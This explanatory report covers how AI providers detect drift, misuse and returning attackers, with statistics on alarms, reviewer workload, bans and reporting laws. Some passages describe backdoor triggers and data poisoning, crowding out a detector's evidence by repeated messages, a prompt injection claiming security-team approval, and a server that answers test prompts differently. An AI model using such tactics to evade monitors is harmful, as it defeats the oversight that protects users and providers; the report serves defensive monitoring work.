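If nothing had changed, a fall this large would happen about 0.5% of the time. An operator running one test at the 5% level would investigate, because that test requires a z of only 1.6. But this operator tests every day for 30 days and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in that time. Each test can then have only a 5% / 30 = 0.17% chance of a false alarm, which requires a z of about 2.9. The daily test therefore doesn't flag the fall, although the number of harmful requests that get through has risen from 10 to 25.

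Running more prompts would improve the chance of detecting a fall. With 500 prompts, the corrected test has about a 36% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 95% on a given day, and with about 1,070 prompts it has an 80% chance. Detecting a fall half as large requires about four times as many prompts.

Measuring the starting point better takes less work. Much of the uncertainty comes from the first day's 490 refusals, which could have been a lucky result. If the operator runs the set 20 times before the watch period and still gets 98% refusals, it knows the normal rate quite precisely. The chance of getting 25 or more answers when it expects 10 would then be less than 1 in 20,000, far below the corrected limit of 1 in 600.

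The operator can also compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the service now answers 17 prompts that it used to refuse and refuses two that it used to answer. If these changes were random, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of at least 17 of the 19 going from refusal to answer would be about 0.04%, which is low enough to flag. *RADE* (2026) recommends tracking the share of prompts whose outcome changes, here 19 of 500, and inspecting those prompts, since some changes may be improvements.

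Testing less often requires a smaller correction for multiple tests. With four weekly tests, the required z falls to about 2.2, so the operator would flag the original result, but perhaps a week late. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. For the invented service, the hourly alarm and a daily run with a well-measured starting point seem better than a weekly test.

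Small test sets can miss real changes in a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the smallest change its 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. One model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after further training on correct medical advice, but with so few requests the drop could have been chance. Kaplan also recommends testing the same model twice to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

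### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

Users sometimes notice a change before the provider's tests detect it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

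On 25 August, a wrong setting caused Claude to put occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and make obvious errors in code. At about the same time, new code for choosing each token exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

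Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

Anthropic doesn't report any effect on refusals, but a fault of this size in a safeguard would be hard to find with the test in the last example. If 0.8% of requests went to faulty servers, only about four of the 500 prompts would reach them, and answering all four would lower the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. If 16% of requests did, about 80 prompts would reach the faulty servers, and the overall rate would fall to 95% only if those servers refused 79% or fewer of them. A provider can find such a fault more easily by logging which server handles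 each request and comparing the servers.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems, but in spring 2026 its tests again failed to catch a decline early. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in products such as its coding agent, Claude Code. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from the instruction to be brief, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a customer testing only the API would have missed the decline.

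InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 ordinary Claude Code session logs and found that the agent had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic hasn't confirmed all of Laurenzo's claims, but the method suits agents because their sequence of actions may change before their success rate does.

Changing how much a model reasons may affect its safety as well as its quality. Kaplan trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would take more resources or power than a task needed. With reasoning on, its answers were almost as good as those of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. The incident tests are therefore worth running at the lowest reasoning setting available to customers, as well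 as at the default.

### Hidden triggers

Tests of a model's answers cannot rule out a hidden trigger. An attacker may train a model to ignore its safeguards when the prompt contains a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the model can pass every test, however often the operator repeats them. Guessing the phrase is impractical. There are about 141 trillion sequences of ten letters, so trying them all at a million a day would take almost 390,000 years.

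*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller is honest, since a pass covers only the prompts in the test.

The operator may still detect that someone has planted a trigger. Further training usually changes weights throughout the model, so one of the hourly tests might detect the change even though its prompts are unrelated to the trigger. Kaplan cites research by Zanbaghi and colleagues that detected planted behaviours from changed answers to a fixed set of questions. Such comparisons cannot detect a trigger that was already there when the operator recorded the first answers. They also fail if the attacker leaves the model alone and adds a few lines of code that forward any prompt containing the trigger phrase to another model. A hash of the surrounding software would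 reveal that code.

Signatures do not protect against a trigger planted during training, because the developer then signs the poisoned model. In a draft proposal for signing AI models and their outputs, Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size. A signature would still show who supplied the model and whether anyone had changed it since it was signed.

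An attacker or dishonest supplier who controls the server can also cheat, for example by recognising the single-letter prompt and answering it with the original model. The operator can make this harder by adding test prompts that look like customers' requests and replacing some of them regularly.

### Telling model drift from user drift

Suppose a service's refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%. The service may have become stricter, or people may be asking for different things. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) mentions a third possible cause, that answers can get worse as prompts grow longer.

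If refusals rise from about 2% to about 3% of prompts, the operator can test whether the customers or the service changed by sending today's service a random sample of prompts from before the rise, with the same earlier messages and documents. If the service still refuses about 2%, the customers have probably changed, and if it refuses about 3%, the service probably has. A figure in between suggests that both have. Because the operator already knows the old rate precisely from live traffic, a sample of about 1,400 old prompts gives an 80% chance of distinguishing 3% from 2%. If the old version is still available, the operator can also send it today's prompts.

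Sorting the traffic by subject may explain the rise. In this example, customers now ask twice as many security questions, but the service handles each kind of question as it did before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Security questions, share of all requests | 11% | 22% |
| Security questions refused | 10% | 10% |
| Other requests refused | 1% | 1% |
| **All requests refused** | **2%** | **3%** |

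If a change in users brings more security questions, they could come from a university course or from the returning attacker, so the operator should check which accounts sent them. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one, because the permanent set may contain very little of what customers now ask.

A change in the model sometimes changes how users behave. If a new classifier wrongly refuses a trainer's request, the trainer may rephrase it three times, and the log may then show four refusals instead of one. Counting only the first message of each conversation removes most of this effect, but it also misses attackers who start with an innocent question.

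## False alarms and the reviewers' workload

Watch-list rules, conversation scores, account profiles, links to banned users and statistical alarms all create work for the same reviewers. In the invented service, the four reviewers can check a total of 100 accounts a day, and most of the accounts they see will be harmless.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

An operator who knows a detector's recall and false-positive rate can work out its precision for any base rate:

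precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that belong to the attacker and trigger an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all accounts that are harmless but trigger an alarm.

Suppose the invented service has a detector with 75% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 15 of the attacker's 20 accounts and 100 of the 199,980 harmless ones, so its precision is 15/115, or 13%. Checking the false alarms alone would take the reviewers all day.

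*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, its precision is only about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion. Raising precision to 66% requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Recall matters much less. At that false-positive rate, a detector that catches 70% of intrusions still has a precision of 58%.

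In the invented service, too, raising recall from 75% to 100% would increase precision from 13% to only 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 23%. Accuracy is a useless measure here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of accounts correctly.

Precision also changes with the attacker's activity. If the attacker opened 200 accounts instead of 20, the same detector would have a precision of 60%. If the operator banned all but two accounts, precision would fall to about 1.5%. Precision may therefore fall during a watch period because the response is working, not because the detector has got worse.

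### A good test result applied to live traffic

Magnet, which adds up the parts of an attack that an account has obtained, had 75% recall and about 95.5% precision on 336 scenarios. Isak and Dressman call this set balanced but do not give the exact split. If half the scenarios were harmless, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks and wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%.

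At that rate, Magnet would flag about 7,100 of the hypothetical service's harmless accounts in a day, along with 15 of the attacker's. Its precision would be 0.2%, and the four reviewers would need more than two months to review one day's alarms.

Six false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%, but even 1% would mean 2,000 false alarms a day. Isak and Dressman drew on failed attack attempts as well as ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so ordinary customers might trigger fewer alarms than the test suggests. But Magnet never removes a component from an account's record, so honest customers will collect more of them over years of use. The operator would need to record which accounts a reviewer has cleared, and flag them again only when they obtain something new.

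Higher precision in the test would not solve the problem. The version that judged each session separately had 96.2% precision, which implies about three false alarms among 168 harmless cases. On the hypothetical service, it would raise roughly 3,600 false alarms a day and find only nine of the attacker's accounts.

### A second stage, and the errors it shares with the first

The operator could pass Magnet's alarms to a more careful detector before anyone reviews them, as some AI companies do with classifier cascades. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

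| | Attacker's accounts | Harmless accounts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active on the service | 20 | 199,980 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by Magnet | 15 | 7,142 | 0.2% |
| Kept by the second stage | 13.5 | 143 | 8.6% |

Precision is now about 40 times as high, although the 156 remaining accounts are still more than the reviewers can check in a day.

This calculation depends on the 2% figure, which is easy to get wrong. If the operator measured it on ordinary customers, it will be too low for the accounts that Magnet flags. Those accounts are unusual because they contain login forms, email templates and other things that look like parts of a phishing attack. Both stages may well wrongly flag a security trainer's account for the same reason. If the second stage keeps 30% of Magnet's false alarms instead of 2%, about 2,140 harmless accounts remain and precision is 0.6%.

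The operator can test the 2% estimate by having reviewers check 200 accounts chosen at random from Magnet's alarms, which takes two days. Nearly all will be harmless. If the second stage keeps about four of the harmless accounts, the estimate is reasonable, but if it keeps 60, both stages are making the same mistakes.

A second stage works best when it uses different evidence from the first. If both stages rely on the conversation, the trainer's request will look suspicious in both. Sign-up details, payment history and the customer's website could show that the trainer works for a real training company, though an attacker may invent such a company too.

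### How many alarms security teams face

More evidence about alarm workloads comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor organisations' networks, than from AI companies. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of which were in the UK. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the team's alarms were false, though the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts, while another reported finding 50 in every 200.

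The interviews also showed that people use "false positive" for two different problems. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a "benign trigger", the tool correctly detects what it was set up to find, but the cause is harmless. One company sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. When the interviewees complained about very high rates of false positives, they mostly meant benign triggers.

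An AI operator should record classifier errors separately from accurate flags on legitimate work, because they need different remedies. If a phishing classifier flags a bread recipe, it needs more training. If it flags a security trainer's imitation login page, the flag is accurate, and the operator needs a way to identify the trainer as a legitimate user. Making the classifier less sensitive to login pages would also help attackers avoid detection.

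Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through managers they knew, so their participants may not be typical. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead analysed four years of logs from one SOC, which contained 115 million network alerts, or about 79,000 a day. The SOC protects a supercomputing centre in Illinois, for which Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of real attacks over two decades, or roughly one a month. The periods differ, so dividing attacks by alerts would give only a crude idea of the alerts' precision.

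Recent surveys suggest that false alarms are still a problem. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, publishes several of these surveys with sponsorship from companies that sell security products. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20%. These answers reflect respondents' experience of their work and don't measure how many alarms were false.

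Some teams never investigate most of their alarms. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports research by the Ponemon Institute, commissioned by a company that sells AI for this work. The research found that the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%. If those seven people each work eight hours and do nothing else, they have about two minutes for each alert they investigate, compared with about 19 minutes per account for the invented service's reviewers.

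Hiring enough people to review every alert is rarely realistic. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also sponsored by a vendor, calculates that reviewing 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take almost 94 analysts working without breaks. Reviewing Magnet's alarms at the invented service's slower pace would take 286 reviewers.

### Missed alarms and tired reviewers

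People who see mostly false alarms may stop believing the true ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. The invented service's detector is far beyond that point, since its 13% precision means that 87% of its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions old advice to burglars to attack while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then accustomed to false alarms.

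In 2013 attackers stole credit card data from customers of Target, a US retailer. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new detection tool had flagged the attackers' malware. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Distrust of the tool's alarms may explain both decisions, although outsiders can't easily confirm this.

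Reviewers also make mistakes on alarms they examine. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts in one European SOC six cases from their own network. The analysts decided correctly whether an alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence reliably predicted whether an analyst's explanation was right. The study is too small to generalise from, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer's verdict is correct.

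At a low base rate, even a modest error rate leads to many wrongful bans. Suppose the invented service's reviewers check 100 flagged accounts, of which 13 are the attacker's, and judge both kinds correctly 83% of the time. They would correctly ban 11 accounts, miss two and wrongly ban 15 honest customers, so more than half their bans would be mistakes. If a colleague independently checked the 26 accounts before they were banned, the wrongful bans would fall to two or three, but two more of the attacker's accounts would escape. The second check would also use a quarter of the next day's capacity.

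Reviewers find it harder to stay alert over a long watch period. If the attacker gives up, they could see 100 harmless accounts every day for weeks. The operator can mix in a few old records from the banned accounts, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many they recognise. Two a day would take up 2% of the reviewers' capacity and give 60 test results in a month.

Teams may also lose people before the monitoring ends. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common tenure in a SOC was three to five years, and 62% of respondents said their employer did too little to keep good people. If one of the hypothetical service's four reviewers leaves, capacity drops to 75 accounts a day, and the replacement will not know the incident as well.

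Managers may underestimate this problem. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 32% of 444 practitioners said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping staff, compared with 59% of security leaders. Only 69 leaders were surveyed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Practitioners considered meaningful work the best way to retain people, ahead of career progression, training and money. Clearing false alarms about security trainers all day is unlikely to feel meaningful, so it makes sense to let reviewers spend some of their time improving the rules that cause them.

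Reviewing phishing pages is tedious but seldom distressing. Reviewers who handle sexual images of children or plans for violence face a more serious risk to their health. Microsoft recommends rotating staff, scheduling breaks, providing peer mentors and learning from content moderation teams, though it acknowledges that rotation and breaks reduce a team's capacity. If each of the four reviewers spent one day in five on other work, the team could check 80 accounts a day, and the operator should set its alarms to match that capacity.

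### Grouping, ranking and retiring alarms

An operator can reduce the workload by reviewing linked accounts together. Suppose 60 of the detector's 100 false alarms come from staff at five security-training companies, the other 40 come from unrelated customers, and the attacker's 15 flagged accounts fall into three clusters. The reviewers then check 48 cases instead of 115.

Precision measured by case falls from 13% to 6%, because grouping combines the attacker's accounts too. This does no harm, since the team finds the same 15 accounts with less work. But a wrong link now affects a whole group. If an attacker uses a stolen account at a training company, reviewers could clear it along with the accounts of the company's staff, so they should look separately at any account that behaves differently from the rest of its group.

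Another option is to start with the alarms that matter most. In Lemon's survey, 47% of respondents put the potential impact on the business first when prioritising incidents, and 37% put the severity of the threat first. Microsoft suggests also considering who is affected and in what setting, since wrong medical advice can do more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question. The operator can combine such judgements with probability by calculating expected harm, the chance that an alarm is real multiplied by the harm if it is. These figures are invented:

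| Alarm | Chance it is real | Harm if real | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused copy of the old phishing template | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| Finished login page with a message to 500 people | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Possible help with a dangerous pathogen | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |

The pathogen alarm ranks first even though it is almost certainly false. Such estimates are very rough, and a tenfold error in the first two rows could reverse their order. Ranking also lets an attacker continue indefinitely if their alarms stay at the bottom of the list and the team never gets that far. Reserving perhaps ten of the 100 daily reviews for alarms chosen at random from the rest of the list would give the team some chance of noticing such an attacker.

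The operator can also save reviewers time by logging matches from rules that no longer find misuse, without sending them for review. If reviewers have checked 200 alarms from a rule and found no misuse, its precision is probably below 1.5%. Deleting the rule would be riskier than logging its matches, since an attacker might later return to an old address. For a rare but very serious kind of misuse, reviewing 200 false alarms may be worthwhile.

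### Triage by AI

In AI triage, a language model investigates each alarm before a person does. It might read the account's conversations, look up the account's payment history, compare the account with banned ones and recommend whether to close the case. The operator can treat AI triage as another second stage, and likewise needs to measure how often it closes true alarms and keeps false ones open.

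Crowley's 2026 survey found that 79% of security teams used AI in some form, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their work. In Lemon's survey, 16% of respondents rated AI and machine-learning tools extremely effective at identifying threats, 36% effective and 13% not effective. The share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16% to 13%. These surveys cover many kinds of AI tool and record opinions, so they do not give an error rate that an operator could put into the formula.

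Isak and Dressman cite a benchmark in which attackers introduced security flaws into software through a series of innocent-looking changes. Language models that reviewed the changes approved about a quarter of the vulnerable ones. A triage model that sees one alarm at a time could similarly miss an attack spread over several accounts.

An attacker can also hide evidence of misuse by repeating messages. When Isak and Dressman copied the messages of one attack session 25 times, the copies crowded out other evidence from the 20 messages that the compressed-history detector reads, and its recall fell from 59% to 43%. Up to 15 copies caused no such drop, so the attacker would need to send a lot of repetitive traffic, which the operator could look for. A more direct method would be a prompt injection, such as a statement in the conversation that the company's security team has approved the account.

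The triage model's own safety filters can stop it from processing harmful material. Isak and Dressman had to remove the filters from the model that labelled their data for this reason. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to read the worst cases. The system should send these cases straight to a reviewer, and must not count a refusal as a finding that the account is harmless.

Reviewers may also trust a well-written recommendation too readily. Crowley considers this a bigger risk than poor tools, and Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many analysts would struggle to spot a wrong explanation. The operator can check for this by hiding the model's recommendation in a sample of cases until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers agree with the model much more often when they see its answer first, they are probably deferring to it.

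Random checks of the cases the model closes will rarely reveal misuse it has missed. Testing it on the records of the 60 banned accounts is more informative, provided nobody used those records to write its instructions. If it closes none of the 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar accounts. The test doesn't show how it would handle a new method of misuse.

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to combine human review with a model's judgement, and the question remains open. To be cautious, the invented service could have the model only order the queue at first, and let it close cases only after its recommendations have matched careful human decisions for several weeks.

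### Customers restricted by mistake

If the invented service automatically banned every account its detector flagged, it would ban 100 honest customers on the first day. With Magnet alone, it would ban about 7,100. Some of these customers would lose access to work they need that day, and those who run an application on the service might be unable to serve their own customers.

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

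| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the latest period, Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or 0.12% of the total. The share of bans that were wrong may be higher, because there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 47,000 bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, since someone who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal. But some honest customers may not know how to appeal, or may move to another service instead.

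An unsuccessful appeal does not prove that a ban was right. In summer 2026, some OpenAI customers lost their accounts. A reply in the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, apparently from OpenAI's staff, attributed this to a known issue that had since been resolved. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, one customer describes appealing and receiving a standard message that OpenAI was upholding its decision. This report is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, the appeal would appear in statistics as unsuccessful even though the ban was a mistake.

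Companies' figures are difficult to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions in its EU report, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. A company that warns people before banning them could therefore look harsher than one that bans them immediately. Anthropic's totals include bans for using Claude from unsupported countries as well as bans for misuse.

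An operator can estimate its error rate by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the customer appealed. If they find six mistakes in 200 bans, the rate is about 3%, though it could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. The reviewers should not see the original decision or the detector's score.

Appeals also take up reviewers' time. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in half a year, or more than 280 a day. At the invented service's pace, handling them would take 11 full-time reviewers. An operator that saves time by banning people on weak evidence may lose much of that time when they appeal.

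### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of accounts the team can review. If the team can review 100 a day, the operator runs the scorer on several ordinary days without raising alarms, ranks each day's accounts by score and finds the threshold that about 100 accounts exceed. The operator should then set the threshold a little higher, because one that averages 100 alarms a day will produce too many on about half of all days. If alarms were independent, a threshold that averages 80 would produce more than 100 on only about 1% of days, but real alarms tend to cluster, so the operator may need an even lower average.

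This method guarantees a manageable queue but ignores how much harm the missed accounts could do. To take that into account, the operator can ask what each additional account found would cost. Suppose the invented service's scorer performs as follows:

| Threshold | Attacker's accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision | Extra reviews for each extra attacker account |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
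| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 44% | – |
| 0.8 | 12 | 40 | 23% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 100 | 13% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 400 | 4% | 151 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 1,601 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds two more of the attacker's accounts but requires 302 more reviews, or 151 per additional account. The final column matters more than precision here because precision averages over all the alarms, including the easy ones with the highest scores.

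If a review costs $20 in staff time, each of those two accounts costs about $3,000 to find. If an undetected account does $5,000 of damage a day, the extra reviews are worth paying for. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 is not, because finding the next account would cost $32,000. On cost alone, the threshold should therefore be 0.5, which requires 417 reviews a day. Reviewers can handle only 100, so the threshold has to be slightly above 0.7.

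When the two methods disagree like this, the operator can use the difference to argue for a larger budget. The 302 extra reviews would cost about $6,000 a day and prevent $10,000 of damage. If nobody will pay for 13 more reviewers, grouping alarms or adding a second stage may provide some of the benefit. Lowering the threshold without more capacity would just create a backlog, and the reviewers might find the attacker's accounts weeks too late.

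The calculation changes if it includes harm to customers. Suppose a wrongful ban does $200 of harm, and reviewers wrongly ban 17% of the harmless accounts they check, the error rate in Moosmann and colleagues' study. Each harmless account sent for review then costs another $34 on average, more than the review itself. Finding each of the two extra accounts costs about $8,100, which is more than the damage it does, so the operator should stay at 0.7. Improving the reviewers' accuracy could be a better investment than hiring more of them.

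The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If an undetected account did only $300 of damage, the best threshold would be 0.8 even without counting wrongful bans, and the reviewers would have just 52 accounts to check. Lowering the threshold to keep them busy would cost more than it saved. They could spend the remaining time handling appeals, checking random unflagged accounts and fixing noisy rules.

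Sometimes the best response to a doubtful alarm is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies". The invented service could, for example, review an account only after alarms on two different days in the same week. If false alarms were independent from day to day, only about one harmless account a week would meet this condition, compared with 700 false alarms under the original rule. An attacker's account that is active every day would trigger its first alarm after 1.3 days on average and its second after 2.7.

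The reduction in reviewers' workload would be smaller in practice because the same security trainers would set off the alarm repeatedly. An attacker who used each account for only one day would never trigger a second alarm. Waiting for a second alarm also gives an active attacker more time, so it is better suited to requests for phishing templates than to requests where a single answer could do serious damage.

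## Acting on a confirmed return and ending the watch

When a reviewer confirms that one of the invented service's accounts belongs to the attacker, the attacker still has 19 others. Banning the confirmed account shows the attacker that the operator can recognise something about their accounts. The attacker may then change the cards, devices and wording on the rest before anyone finds them.

### Blocking, limiting, banning or waiting

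The mildest response is to block the request and leave the account open. This prevents the immediate harm and inconveniences a customer only slightly if the reviewer is wrong, but it lets an attacker keep experimenting. In one case Anthropic investigated, an AI developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer later used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

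The operator can also limit the account, for example by capping its daily requests or removing its ability to send email. An attacker may mistake a cap for an ordinary restriction on new customers. A ban stops all misuse through that account, though an attacker with other accounts can switch to one of them.

Finally, the operator can leave the accounts open for a short time, trace others linked to them, and remove the whole group at once. Suppose investigators have found six of an attacker's 20 accounts, and each account does $5,000 of damage a day. If they ban the six now, the attacker disguises the other 14, which run for another ten days and do $700,000 of damage. If they wait two days, all 20 accounts do $200,000 of damage. Each extra account they find prevents ten days of damage, or $50,000, so waiting is worthwhile if they expect to find more than four. If they find 12 of the 14, the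 remaining two do another $100,000 of damage, for a total of $300,000.

These figures are guesses, and investigators can always hope to find one more account. They should therefore set a deadline before they start waiting. The delay also harms the people who receive the phishing emails, so somebody outside the investigation should approve it. If a single answer could help someone kill people, the operator should block it immediately.

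Anthropic's stated practice with proxy services is close to the last option. It tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can act against that organisation's whole operation. Once it is confident that requests belong to an illicit campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts. It does not say how long attribution takes or how much misuse continues in the meantime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists attribution before bans, but only "where the evidence allows". The invented service doesn't need the attacker's name if it can tell which accounts belong together.

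Anthropic's investigation of the virology platform whose operator returned within days of a ban began with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company's classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so it could have closed the case. Instead, it investigated further and found the platform, which served dozens of researchers. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic.

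After the operator returned, Anthropic learned more about the project, including that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal. But Claude also helped edit the research and wrote much of the code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether it left any accounts open on purpose, but the case illustrates that watching a returning user can reveal more about a project while also letting the user get more help with it.

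Removing a whole group is also less effective if the attacker has another group ready, as Alibaba's operators did. Anthropic has therefore made some of Claude's output less useful to them. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the summaries are less useful for training another model. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't alter the messages, tools or system prompt that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. Altering them is a common way to expose the reasoning. The invented service could similarly put a permanent training notice on every imitation login page. Honest trainers would lose little, and the notice would also cover accounts that nobody has linked to the attacker.

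### Attackers who switch to another model

A successful fix may move the misuse elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

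This is good evidence that safeguards influence which model an attacker chooses, but it is only one case. An attacker who moves to another company usually disappears from the first company's logs, so no provider can measure how often attackers switch.

Moving an attacker to a weaker model can still reduce the harm. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had less strict biology safeguards than Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model could have given. For phishing, the benefit would probably be smaller, because an old model can write a convincing email.

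A provider should look for the attack on all its models, especially the older ones. If misuse falls by 90 requests a day on the newest model and rises by 80 on an older one, the fix has prevented very little. Misuse on other companies' models is harder to follow. After finding that a network of deceptive dating apps used several companies' models, Anthropic shared details with the other providers. An operator can also share a prompt template or a description of the method, after removing customers' data.

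### When a return must be reported

A confirmed return may start a legal deadline, but most misuse will fall below the thresholds in the main AI laws.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

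- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

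The phishing attacker in the example does $100,000 of damage a day and would need 27 years to reach $1 billion. Even then, the attack would probably not qualify, because a person directs it. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge are below the threshold of 50 deaths.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a user's plan for a shooting would not normally trigger it. An organisation that only runs an application on a frontier model has no duty to report under SB 53, but it can do so voluntarily through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which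 accepts confidential reports from the public.

New York uses the same four-part definition but allows only 72 hours to report. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A cautious developer would count from the earlier moment, so investigators should record when they learned each important fact. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

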